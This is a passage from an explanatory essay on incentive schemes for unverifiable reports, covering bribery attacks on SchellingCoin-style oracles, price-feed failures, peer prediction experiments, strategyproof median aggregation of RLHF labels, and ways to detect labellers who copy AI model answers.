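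Buterin discusses several defences against the attack. One lets the next round decide who deserved a reward in this one, so that an attacker has to corrupt every later round as well. But if the attacker actually pays everyone in some distant round, people in the round before have a reason to go along with that result, and so on back to the present. Paul Sztorc's simpler defence makes people risk a large deposit when the vote is close. If being on the losing side can cost £200, the bribe has to exceed £202. The attack still works, but the attacker has to put up about a hundred times as much money.

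Voters could also try to exploit the attacker. If 51% vote for the truth and 49% for the lie, the truth wins and the attacker has to pay the 49%. But each voter in the 51% would earn more by voting for the lie, so the plan fails unless something binds them to it.

Someone who would lose from a false result could offer a competing bribe. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, another post on the forum, points out that only the losing side of such a contest pays. Suppose one side promises its voters £4 on top of the normal reward if it loses, and the other side promises £1 on the same terms. Voters are then indifferent when the first side has a 4/(4 + 1) = 80% chance of winning. The post takes 80% to be the chance that each person votes for that side, but that would make its victory nearly certain in a large group. With 101 independent voters, the side has an 80% chance of winning if each person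 has about a 54% chance of voting for it. The losing side can therefore expect to pay nearly half of the voters even when the bribes are very unequal, which should deter anyone who might face a rival with more money.

*Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* describes a scheme that doesn't pay reporters for agreeing. Instead, they own tokens that entitle them to fees from people who ask questions, and whoever asks the next question removes the tokens of anyone who answered the last one falsely. A false result requires the owners of at least half the tokens to lie or abstain. If the tokens are worth £10 million and become worthless on removal, a false result costs these owners at least £5 million. This is enough to deter them if all reporters together would gain less than £5 million from the false result, including from side bets. The scheme depends on later questioners knowing the truth and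 acting on it, so it suits election results better than essay grades.

Buterin's analysis of the bribe assumes that few people value honesty for its own sake. Bitcoin has a similar weakness, because an attacker could promise to compensate people who help maintain a false version of its ledger. Buterin notes that Bitcoin has survived regardless, and says that schemes like SchellingCoin may also work in practice without being sound in theory.

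### How real price feeds have fared

The blockchain Flare runs a price feed much like SchellingCoin. According to its documentation, Flare updates its main prices every 90 seconds, and reporters first commit to a price and then reveal it. Flare pays reporters whose prices fall in the middle half, with a random draw for prices exactly on the boundary, and pays more to those within a fixed percentage of the adopted value. To meet Flare's minimum conditions, reporters must also be within a 0.5% band around the median in 80% of rounds.

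Prices of widely traded currencies suit such a scheme about as well as anything could, because they are public and easy to look up. Even so, if most reporters used the same faulty source, the few with a better one would lose pay under these rules, and after enough rounds they would fail to meet the minimum conditions.

Reporters can end up with the same source without conspiring. According to the community-run Connect Everything Newsletter, developers sold one pricing algorithm to several reporters on Flare and its sister network Songbird, and the buyers then looked like colluders without knowing why. The newsletter is a weak source, but collusion is indeed hard to identify, because honest reporters who use the same data, buyers of the same software and members of a cartel can all submit nearly identical prices.

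Voting weight is another weak point. A few extreme reports have little effect on the median unless the accounts sending them hold most of the weight. CryptoSlate's *OracleSwap suspends FTSO operation after private keys compromised* describes how one of Flare's nearly 40 reporters lost control of its account keys. Other people had lent this reporter their voting weight, and the article advised them to withdraw it before an attacker could use it.

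Reviewers have also found mistakes in the code that decides whom to pay or which prices to trust. Zellic's *Large rewardSpread due to miscalculation*, from a security audit of the Nibiru blockchain, describes a program that paid reporters within a band around the weighted median. If the standard deviation of the reports was wider than the normal band, the program used the standard deviation instead. If four of five equally weighted reporters give 100 and the fifth gives 200, the standard deviation around the median is about 45, so the program would pay anyone who reported between 55 and 145.

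Immunefi's *Spread calculation discrepancy allows wildly divergent prices to be accepted* describes a check meant to reject a median when the reported prices differ too much. With an even number of reporters, the check compared only the two middle prices, so reports of 60, 100, 101 and 180 could pass. Code reviews found both flaws, so they show how easily such rules go wrong, but they are not evidence of theft.

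### Output agreement and peer prediction

Crowdsourcing platforms often can't check answers either. The simplest solution is output agreement, which pays people when their answer matches a peer's, but it can discourage people with unusual experiences from reporting honestly. Suppose 90% of diners like a restaurant. A diner who had a bad meal lowers their estimate but still thinks there is a 70% chance that another diner liked it. This diner is more likely to be paid for reporting "good" than for honestly reporting "bad".

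Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, is meant to correct this. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) explains that the method treats each report as a forecast of a randomly chosen peer's report. In the restaurant example, "bad" counts as a forecast that the peer has a 70% chance of reporting "good", and "good" counts as a forecast of about 92%. The organiser must know these probabilities in advance. The payment follows a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their highest expected score when they state what they believe.

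Under the Brier score, a common rule, the diner with the bad meal expects 0.58 for reporting "bad" and 0.48 for reporting "good" if everyone else is honest. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. Everyone reporting "good" whatever they ate is also an equilibrium, because each person scores 0.99 and anyone who switches to "bad" scores only 0.82. It pays more than honesty, which averages 0.83. Everyone reporting "bad" is an equilibrium too, although it pays only 0.02.

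Peer prediction always has an uninformative equilibrium, as *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes, citing Waggoner and Chen. If nobody else's report depends on what they saw, a person can't gain by basing their own report on what they saw. A better payment formula can still change which equilibrium pays most, and Kong and colleagues show how to make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium when there are two possible reports. But a new formula can bring new problems. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) mentions a payment rule under which workers can collude by always giving the least likely answer.

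People can profit from collusion without everyone taking part. Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, analyse how large the group must be when its members agree before they know their own impressions. Suppose there are 101 diners and each is paid their average score against all the others. Just seven diners who agree to always report "good" earn slightly more on average than if they had stayed honest. If each member insists on gaining even after a bad meal, the group needs 21 people.

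### Peer prediction against flat pay

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people find these equilibria. They recruited 1,988 people on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to play 861 games based on a Halloween story. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. M&M's make up 20% of the candy at A and 70% at B, and the rest is gummy bears. Each player privately receives one candy, then tells a clown which kind it was, and may lie.

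In four of the five treatments, the clown's payment depended on the other players' claims. Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round.

| Payment rule | Expected pay if everyone is honest | Games that ended in an uninformative equilibrium | Games that ended with everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|
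| Three players, highest pay ($1.50) for matching on M&M's | $0.91 | 46% with everyone claiming M&M's | about 5% |
| Three players, $1.50 for any match and $0.10 otherwise | $0.98 | 36% with everyone claiming gummy bears | under 4% |
| Four players, identical claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | 11% with random claims, under 5% with a three-to-one split | none |
| Four players, identical claims pay at most $0.15 | $0.50 | under 2% | none |

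Under the second rule, output agreement, players settled on claiming gummy bears because these were slightly more common overall (55%), although both candies paid the same. Some said afterwards that they had coordinated deliberately. The last two rules mostly prevented coordination but didn't restore honest reporting. Under the third, more than half of the players made claims that were almost unrelated to their candy.

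In the fifth treatment, people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two thirds of them were honest in every round. Only about 15% to 20% were under the first, third and fourth rules. Players under the first rule earned an average of $1.13 per round, so the organisers paid about 26% more for much less honest reports.

This is strong evidence that paying for agreement can lead people to lie when they would otherwise have been honest. But the players on flat pay also didn't see anyone else's claims, which may explain part of the difference. Kong and colleagues add that the task took almost no effort and that nobody had told the players about the honest equilibrium, as a real organiser presumably would.

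The effort that honest reporting takes may matter most. Gao and colleagues suspect that people on flat pay were honest because honesty was easiest, and they think peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where honesty takes much more effort than strategic play. A flat fee gives nobody a reason to read a long essay carefully. But when an essay takes effort to read, people are also more tempted to agree on an answer that needs no reading, like the jurors who all report 0.5.

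Some studies are more encouraging. In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested various social and financial incentives on online workers analysing content. Workers were more accurate when money was at stake and the instructions made them think about how their peers would answer, while most other incentives had weak effects. Gao and colleagues note that one of the financial incentives used a description of the Bayesian truth serum, a scheme that also asks people to predict others' answers. They also describe a survey by John and colleagues in which more psychologists admitted to questionable research practices when this scheme determined the incentives.

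These results are compatible with the Halloween experiment. Players who meet the same partners 20 times can learn to ignore the candy, while a worker who answers once, without seeing anyone else's answers, has little to coordinate on except the material itself. The evidence is still thin, and *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) finds that a 2020 study of peer prediction for long-term forecasts didn't provide convincing evidence either.

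### When people see more than they can report

Reports can lose their meaning even if nobody tries to collude. In the essay-grading example from Frongillo and colleagues, graders near the threshold for a "high" grade had a reason to switch to "low", and the threshold drifted until nobody reported "high". They also prove a general condition for a threshold to last. Under output agreement, someone whose impression is exactly at the threshold must think a peer is equally likely to be above or below it.

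This condition makes it hard for an organiser to set a standard. Suppose raters form an impression of an AI system's answer on a scale from 0 to 10 but can report only "acceptable" or "not acceptable". Impressions average 6, and half of their variance is personal error, as in the essay example, so a rater expects a peer's impression to lie halfway between their own and 6. If the organiser asks for "acceptable" only above 8, a rater whose impression is 8.2 expects a peer's to be 7.1 and does better to report "not acceptable". A rater would need an impression above 10 to expect a peer's to be above 8, so after one round in which everyone adjusts fully, nobody reports "acceptable".

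A lenient standard also fails, because it becomes more lenient. If the threshold is 5, a rater expects to earn more by reporting "acceptable" for any impression above 4, since a rater at 4 expects a peer to be at 5. The threshold falls to 4, then to 2 and then below 0, at which point every answer is rated acceptable. Only a threshold of 6 is an equilibrium, and any small error starts a drift away from it. Frongillo and colleagues find that comparing reports across several tasks can make a scheme more stable, but such schemes also often allow only one threshold, which may not be the one the organiser wants.

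The threshold drifts faster when personal error makes up more of each impression. In the essay example, the distance between the threshold and the average could double each round. If the variance from error is 1% of the variance from quality, the distance grows by 1% per round and takes about 70 rounds to double. Any such drift should be slow for exchange prices, because people who look them up see nearly the same figure. Graders who form their own impressions of an essay disagree much more, so their threshold can move quickly.

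## Using a median to collect human feedback on AI outputs

Anyone who collects ratings of AI answers has to choose the labellers before choosing how to combine their ratings, because labellers have a reason to rate honestly under a median only if they care about the result and not about matching their colleagues.

### Who the labellers are

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest asking the people an AI system will affect or, if there are too many, a representative group like those selected for citizens' assemblies. A nurse on such a panel who finds a medical chatbot too cautious has close to a pure outcome motive, because the nurse wants the chatbot to change and gains nothing by agreeing with the other members.

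Ordinary users are in a similar position. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies feedback from anonymous users, for whom contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are not feasible. Without such checks, users get no reward for matching anyone else's feedback and have little reason to be careful. Someone who wants more influence can also open several accounts.

Paid annotators usually face checks. *StoryAlign* (2026), a project on judging AI-written stories, hired students of English under contract and reviewed a random sample after every 50 groups of annotations. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences between AI answers in several countries, used attention tests for 9.4% of the tasks in its training phase and later asked for written reasons for 28% of the annotations. It removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks.

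These checks mostly reward care, but others compare annotators with one another or with the developer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) mentions agreement among annotators and with the designers' own "gold" labels as ways to validate annotations. It also raises the question of whether developers should drop annotators who give too many unexpected responses. If they do, an annotator with unusual views can keep the job by guessing what colleagues will say, or what the developer thinks if the check uses gold labels.

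A study can report how often its annotators agree without paying them for agreeing. *RideWay* (2026), a test of AI agents that book rides, used salaried staff and interns as annotators and reports that two of them agreed on 78.3% of 23 pairs. That figure describes the quality of the labels, and the annotators' salaries need not depend on it. But an annotator who suspects that a manager looks at individual agreement rates still has a reason to conform. Paid workers do respond to incentives of this kind. Hao and Duan cite studies in which many Mechanical Turk workers lied in screening questions, for example about which devices they owned, to get better-paid tasks.

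Outsiders often can't tell which motive is at work. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) looked for information on how Google trained and screened labellers for its early Gemini models and found only broad statements about good practice.

Some labellers may have no settled opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data. For 18.6% of prompts, this reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful, and it shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The proof that truth-telling is the best choice under a median assumes that each person has an ideal value, so it doesn't cover answers that people make up on the spot.

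### How developers combine the labels

In the basic form of RLHF that Conitzer and colleagues describe, only one person judges each set of answers, so there is nothing to take a median of. Disagreements between people only show up when a reward model learns from all the labels together.

Other projects collect several labels for the same item. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) used three annotators per sample and settled disagreements by review and aggregation rules. Hao and Duan describe a plain average as the current practice. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many prominent developers take a majority vote and treat the size of the majority as noise.

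A majority vote is also a median. If labellers report 1 when they prefer the first answer and 0 when they prefer the second, the median of an odd number of labels is the majority's label. A labeller who cares only about the majority's label can't gain by lying. But most people who want to steer a model care about what it does after training on thousands of labels, and majority voting isn't strategyproof when labellers care about that.

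Suppose three labellers compare short, medium and long answers to the same question, two at a time.

| Labeller | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | short | medium | long |
| Second | medium | short | long |
| Third | long | medium | short |

If everyone is honest, medium beats both of the others by two votes to one. Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward model trained on majority labels ranks answers by how many of these contests they win, so training favours medium. If the first labeller instead claims to prefer long to medium, medium still beats short and short still beats long, but long now beats medium. Each answer wins one contest, so training favours none of them and the model goes on producing all three. The lie helps the first labeller if they love short answers and hardly mind whether the others are medium or long.

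The first labeller couldn't have told this lie if each labeller had reported an ideal length instead. The median would have been medium, and the first labeller could only have moved it towards long. In the comparisons, this labeller claimed to prefer both short and long answers to medium ones, a preference that nobody can express by reporting a single length.

Conitzer and colleagues also note that evaluators who give scores can benefit from exaggerating under a mean but not under a median, as long as their only goal is to bring the median closer to their own rating. That condition excludes anyone who is rewarded for agreement.

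More broadly, they propose that training include an explicit step for combining opinions. A jury could rank the answers to each prompt, and a rule the developer has openly chosen would combine the rankings into one. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and the developer could combine the predicted ratings of a representative sample. The second version doesn't need a new jury for every prompt, so it makes a median much easier to apply at scale.

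### A median of what labellers value

The most developed proposal of this kind, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes the median of what labellers value instead of the median of their labels, so labellers don't have to judge the same answers.

The paper describes every answer by d numbers, called features, such as how formal or how detailed it is. Labeller i has a weight for each feature, and the reward they get from an answer is

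rᵢ = θᵢ₁φ₁ + θᵢ₂φ₂ + … + θᵢdφd,

where the φs are the answer's features and the θs are the labeller's weights. A positive weight means that the labeller wants more of the feature, and a negative weight means less. In practice, the features could come from inside an existing language model, and most would have no simple name.

Each labeller compares n pairs of answers. The chance that they prefer answer a to answer b is

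e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

If the two rewards are equal, the chance is 50%, and if a's reward is higher by 1, it is about 73%. The developer wants the model whose answers give the labellers the highest average reward. Each labeller wants answers that are rewarding to them personally, so the labellers are outcome-motivated reporters.

One labeller can do a lot of damage if the developer estimates everyone's weights and maximises the average reward. The following example is adapted from the paper. There are five labellers, and no one's weights may exceed 4. Four of them care only about the first feature, with a weight of 1, and the fifth cares only about the second feature, also with a weight of 1. The model can give one of two answers:

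| | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |

Answer A is worth 9 to each of the first four labellers, or 36 in total. Answer B is worth 0.1 to the fifth and nothing to anyone else. But the fifth labeller can pretend to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 4. The developer then thinks that B is worth 40 and trains the model to give it, so the other four labellers each lose 9 and the fifth gains 0.1. If the developer used the median of each weight instead, the third feature would have a weight of 0, because four of the five labellers give it that weight, and the model would give answer A.

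Ordinary RLHF, which pools all labels without estimating separate weights, leaves less room for this kind of exaggeration. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that labellers always pick the answer they prefer and that the model later faces the same mix of choices as in training. Under those conditions, RLHF has the same effect on everyone as letting a randomly drawn labeller decide each choice. Each labeller has only one vote on a choice, however much they care about it, and does best by answering honestly.

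That result applies to a model that chooses between two given answers. A chatbot, however, can give countless answers, and labellers who want one of them to win may gain by underrating its strongest rival. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that labellers become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their labels.

### What strategyproofness costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also proves that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of labellers. With five labellers, this limit is a fifth, however many comparisons they make.

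The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If each possible answer has its own feature, labellers can have almost any ranking of the answers, so a deterministic strategyproof method must either always pick the favourite answer of one labeller, the dictator, or choose between only two answers. Suppose there are five labellers. The dictator values answer A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other four each value A at almost nothing and B at 1. The method must choose A, for a total value of about 1, although B would give 4.99. Choosing between two fixed answers is no better, since both may be worthless to everyone.

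To avoid this result, the paper assumes that the model can reach any combination of average feature values within a fixed range for each feature, say from −1 to 1. The developer could then make answers more formal without making them longer or less friendly. The best model for a given set of weights sets each feature to the top of its range if its weight is positive and to the bottom if it is negative. Taking the median of each weight is therefore equivalent to a separate majority vote on each feature, in which labellers vote for more or less of it.

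### The algorithm step by step

The paper calls its method Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It has five steps:

1. For each labeller, find the weights that make their actual comparisons most probable.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights the labeller was using. The region shrinks as the labeller makes more comparisons.
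3. Pick one set of weights from each labeller's region and take the median of each weight. Repeating this for every possible choice gives a whole collection of possible medians.
4. Score each possible model by the lowest average reward it could get under any of these medians.
5. Adopt the model with the highest score.

The fourth step, the pessimistic one, keeps the developer from choosing a model that looks good only because the labellers' comparisons provide little information about the answers it would give.

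### Why truth is only approximately the best report

Suppose first that labellers could submit their weights directly. A labeller with a positive weight on formality wants formality at the top of its range, which happens whenever the median weight is positive. As with a single score, misreporting can't bring the median closer to the labeller's own weight, so it can't turn a negative median positive. The same is true of every other feature, and because the model can adjust each feature separately, the labeller can't trade a worse result on one for a better result on another. Truthful reporting is therefore exactly optimal. The paper shows that this holds even if the developer is unsure of everyone else's weights.

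Real labellers submit comparisons, and chance can give an honest labeller's estimated weight the wrong sign. Suppose a labeller's weight on formality is 0.1 and each comparison is between two answers that differ only by one unit of formality. The labeller chooses the more formal answer 52.5% of the time. After 100 comparisons, there is about a 27% chance that they have chosen the less formal answer more often, which makes their estimated weight negative. They can avoid this by choosing the more formal answer every time. After 1,000 honest comparisons the risk is only about 5%, so there is less to gain from exaggerating.

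Honesty here means picking each answer with exactly the probability that the formula gives. An honest labeller therefore sometimes picks the answer they like less, and someone who always picks their favourite counts as misreporting.

The paper puts a limit on what labeller i can gain by misreporting. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain is at most

C × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant and κᵢ is larger if the labeller's comparisons say little about some of the things the model might be trained to do. Making four times as many comparisons of the same kind halves the limit. More features raise it.

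The remaining lies should do little harm. The paper argues that a labeller's weakly dominant strategies never reverse the sign of a weight and at most exaggerate its size. Exaggeration makes the developer less likely to get the sign wrong, so the paper gives the same performance guarantee whether labellers are honest or exaggerate in this way.

According to that guarantee, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

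C × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + C × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures how poorly the least informative labeller's comparisons cover the best model. The first term is for the difference between the median and the mean and shrinks as the number of labellers grows. The second is for errors in estimating the weights. It shrinks with more comparisons per labeller but grows with the number of labellers. If a developer doubles the number of labellers, each of them has to make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second term where it was, or eight times as many in total. The constants have no stated values, so a developer can't use the formula to work out how many comparisons to pay for.

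### When features can't vary separately

The assumption about independent features is the weakest part of the argument. A model can't fill its answers with examples and also keep them very short. Suppose it has to choose between an answer with one unit of examples and an answer with one unit of brevity, and three labellers have these weights:

| Labeller | Examples | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 |
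| Second | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 5 | 4 |
| Median | 1 | 2 |

The median weight on brevity is higher than the one on examples, so the model gives the short answer, although the first and third labellers both prefer the answer with examples. If the first labeller instead reports a weight of 3 on examples, the median weight on examples rises to 3 and the model gives the answer with examples. The first labeller therefore benefits from misreporting even if labellers submit their weights directly and there is no estimation error.

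Coordinate-wise medians have the same problem when preferences are not separable, but here it comes from limits on what the model can do. A developer could try to choose features that vary independently, but features taken from inside a language model are not guaranteed to do so.

### Charging labellers for their influence

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) use payments to keep labellers honest. Labellers report how strongly they favour each answer, as probabilities that add up to 1. In one example, a labeller gives the first of two answers 0.6 and everyone else gives it 0.2. The developer takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales the two numbers to add up to 1. With honest reports, the first answer ends up with 1/3. If the labeller who favours it reports 13/15 instead of 0.6,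 that answer ends up with exactly 0.6.

Park and colleagues' remedy is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, from the same family as the Groves–Clarke mechanisms discussed earlier. The developer adopts the result with the smallest total distance to all reports and charges each labeller for the extra distance their report adds between the result and the other labellers' reports. Reporting truthfully is then a dominant strategy.

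If we apply this to the five raters with ideal values of 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9 and use squared distance, the result is the mean, 5.6. Without the rater at 8, the result would be 5, and the total squared distance to the other four raters would be 1.44 lower, so this rater pays 1.44. Adding the rater's own squared distance from the result, 5.76, gives a total of 7.20. If the rater reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 6 and their own squared distance falls to 4, but the charge rises to 4. The total is then 8, so exaggerating now leaves the rater worse off.

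In the special case where distance means ordinary distance, the result is the median and nobody pays anything. This is because the total distance to the other four raters' reports is the same everywhere between their two middle reports, and the median of all five always lies in that range.

Park and colleagues admit that most RLHF systems don't impose such charges. They suggest a government could impose them through taxes, or an AI company could build them into labellers' pay. A citizens' panel would probably object to paying for its influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists output agreement and the Bayesian truth serum as other ways to use payments to get honest answers. Under output agreement, though, labellers can also earn the money by conforming.

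### Strong preferences and minority views

The median protects against exaggeration because it does not depend on how far a report lies above or below it. For the same reason, it gives no extra influence to preferences that really are strong. Suppose a model can set the plainness of its wording anywhere from −1 to 1, and five labellers each place a weight on plain wording. Three of them slightly prefer richer prose and have a weight of −1. The other two read English as a second language and have a weight of 4. The table shows the results of three methods if everyone is honest.

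| Method | Plain wording | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the weights | 1 | 1 |
| Median of the weights | −1 | −1 |
| A random labeller decides each answer | −0.2 on average | −0.2 |

The median weight is −1, so the model avoids plain wording as far as it can. It would do the same if the other two labellers had a weight of 400 instead of 4. The mean gives the best result here, but only because the reports are honest. If the two labellers' true weight were 1, the best setting would be −1, but they could make the mean favour plain wording by claiming a weight of 4. The developer would see the same reports in both cases, and so couldn't tell from them whether the two labellers were exaggerating.

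This example also shows a mistake in the performance guarantee of *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The proof of the guarantee's first term treats the median of many labellers' weights as close to their mean. This is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the mean, but false if they are lopsided. If 60% of a population have a weight of −1 and 40% have a weight of 4, recruiting more labellers makes it more certain that their median is −1. The average reward stays 2 points below the best possible, however many labellers and comparisons there are.

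Letting a random labeller decide each answer is also strategyproof, and it gives the minority influence in proportion to its size. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can approximately reproduce the lottery's average effect by varying its answers. They also prove that, because the lottery does not account for how much people care, it can lose almost all of the achievable benefit when a small group cares strongly and a large majority leans slightly the other way.

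Such extreme cases didn't appear in tests on real data. The tests used choices about kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems, and the preferences of 2,387 people between AI answers. In each test, the lottery lost only a limited share of the possible benefit. These results are encouraging for methods that ignore the strength of preferences, but they don't measure the loss from a median, which gives the minority less than the lottery does. Even with the lottery, some of the people who compared AI answers ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

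A developer can instead set a limit on how much anyone may lose and maximise the average reward within that limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that this protects the people who would be harmed most but lowers the average reward. This method relies on what people say would harm them, so they may have a reason to misreport.

More detailed questions can reveal how much people care. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent group from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the range of views, and how quickly people answer also partly indicates how strongly they feel. But once labellers know that strong preferences count for more, they have a reason to fake them, for example by answering faster.

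The developer may not need a single answer for everyone on matters like plain wording. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that learn a separate reward model for each group of people, or adapt to each user. The two labellers who need plain wording could then have it without imposing it on the other three. Personalization doesn't work for decisions that must be the same for everyone, such as whether a model should help with a dangerous request.

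## Detecting collapsed reports and rewarding accuracy instead

An organiser who receives nearly identical reports can't tell from the agreement alone whether the raters all know the answer or have all settled on the same value. Suppose two groups of five raters score four AI answers from 0 to 10. The organiser prepared the answers as two pairs, and the second answer in each pair is a damaged copy of the first.

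| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proof | 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 |
| Same proof with a fatal error | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 6 |
| Accurate summary | 6, 6, 6, 6, 5 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 |
| Same summary with a false claim | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 6 |

In both groups, four of the five raters always agree with each other and the fifth is one point away, so two raters drawn at random give the same score 60% of the time. But group A's median falls from 8 to 2 when the proof contains a fatal error, while group B's stays at 7 no matter what the group is rating.

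### Checking whether reports follow the items

The most direct check is to mix in items with known answers and see how often the raters get them right. If nobody can say what score an item deserves, the organiser can use pairs whose scores must differ, such as the sound and damaged proofs in the table. The organiser only needs to know that the sound proof deserves the higher score, not whether it deserves an 8 or a 6.

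The organiser can also look at how much the median varies across ordinary items. This takes no preparation, but it is weaker evidence, because equally good answers should get equal scores. A median of 7 for all four answers is suspicious only if the answers differ in quality.

Varied scores don't prove careful reading either. Raters may have settled on a cue they can see at a glance, such as length, and give long answers an 8 and short ones a 4. They would pass all of these checks if the sound answers happened to be longer. To catch this, the organiser can make the damaged copy the longer one. The checks also have to look like ordinary items, or raters can answer them honestly and report 7 for everything else.

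Many studies use a simpler check that only catches people who aren't reading. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), participants labelled posts in bundles of 30. Three items in each bundle came with an instruction to choose a particular label, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the three. A rater who reads everything but gives every real item the same label would always pass such a check, and with only two labels to choose from, even someone clicking at random would pass half the time.

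### When labellers copy the same AI model

Labellers who all paste the items into the same AI model would probably pass the checks too, since a good model can detect a fatal error in a proof. Their reports depend on the items' content, but five copies of one model's opinion provide little more information than one. Panels of AI judges have a similar weakness. *JABER* (2026) notes that AI judges' errors are correlated, so several judgments may contain much less independent evidence than their number suggests. By a standard formula, if the errors of five equally accurate judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their judgments reduces random error only as much as averaging about 1.7 independent judges would.

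Copying is common in writing tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers through crowdsourcing. Of those 100, 44 had seen AI-generated answers, and the share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, with 28 of the 44 mentioning each. Fourteen had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar.

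Most of these signs are useless for numerical ratings, which contain no writing to examine. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) tests two detection methods, both for open-ended questions. Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* describes a tool that looks for behaviour such as pasting text and switching tabs, but it works only on free-text questions. Speed and similarity still apply to ratings, but a reward for being at the median encourages similar ratings.

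Detecting fully automated participants seems easier. Prolific also offers a check for AI agents that works with any type of question, and reports 100% accuracy in testing. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* used an automated check of this kind on 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. Retraction Watch reported in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that the answer for now is "not yet", though two of the study's authors work for Prolific. Such a check wouldn't detect a person who asks a chatbot for a score and types it in by hand, because that person isn't an AI agent.

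If the organiser wants labellers to use AI, it matters when they see the model's output. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) saw it only after making their own first judgment, so the organiser had an independent human label to compare with it.

### Looking for what the AI model doesn't explain

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a test for copying that needs only the labels. It builds on a score that adds a bonus when two raters give the same label to the same item and subtracts a penalty when they give the same label to different items. In the table, group A scores 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, while group B scores 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 because its raters match just as often on different items.

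This score alone doesn't catch copying. Suppose labellers say which of two answers, A or B, is better, and the AI model picks each half the time. Honest labellers side with the model on 70% of questions, and any two of them agree on 80%. Copiers always give the model's answer, so they agree with each other on every question. Zhang and colleagues propose that the organiser ask an AI model the same questions, then compare only questions that the model answered the same way.

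| Two labellers | Ordinary score | Score among questions with the same AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22 |
| One copier, one honest | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.70 = 0 |
| Both copiers | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |

Copiers do worse than honest labellers under the ordinary score while they are rare, but better once more than a quarter of the labellers copy. Under the adjusted score, copiers always get zero because their answers never vary among questions where the AI model gave the same answer. Honest labellers still score above zero because they agree in ways that the model's answer doesn't predict.

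Zhang and colleagues tested this on real labels, including 10,461 comparisons of AI answers. They replaced some labellers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. The table shows how likely each method was to score a real labeller above a cheater, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Comparing AI answers: average | Comparing AI answers: worst tenth of trials | Toxic comments: average |
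|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 or less | 0.60 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 0.68 | 0.41 or less | 0.85 |
| Ordinary bonus and penalty | 0.70 | 0.43 or less | 0.89 |
| Adjusted for the AI's answers | 0.85 | 0.77 or less | 0.91 |

In the worst trials, every method except the adjusted one did worse than a coin toss, so an organiser who relied on the others would have thrown out the careful labellers first. AI answers to a sample of half the questions were enough to beat the ordinary score in nearly all cases.

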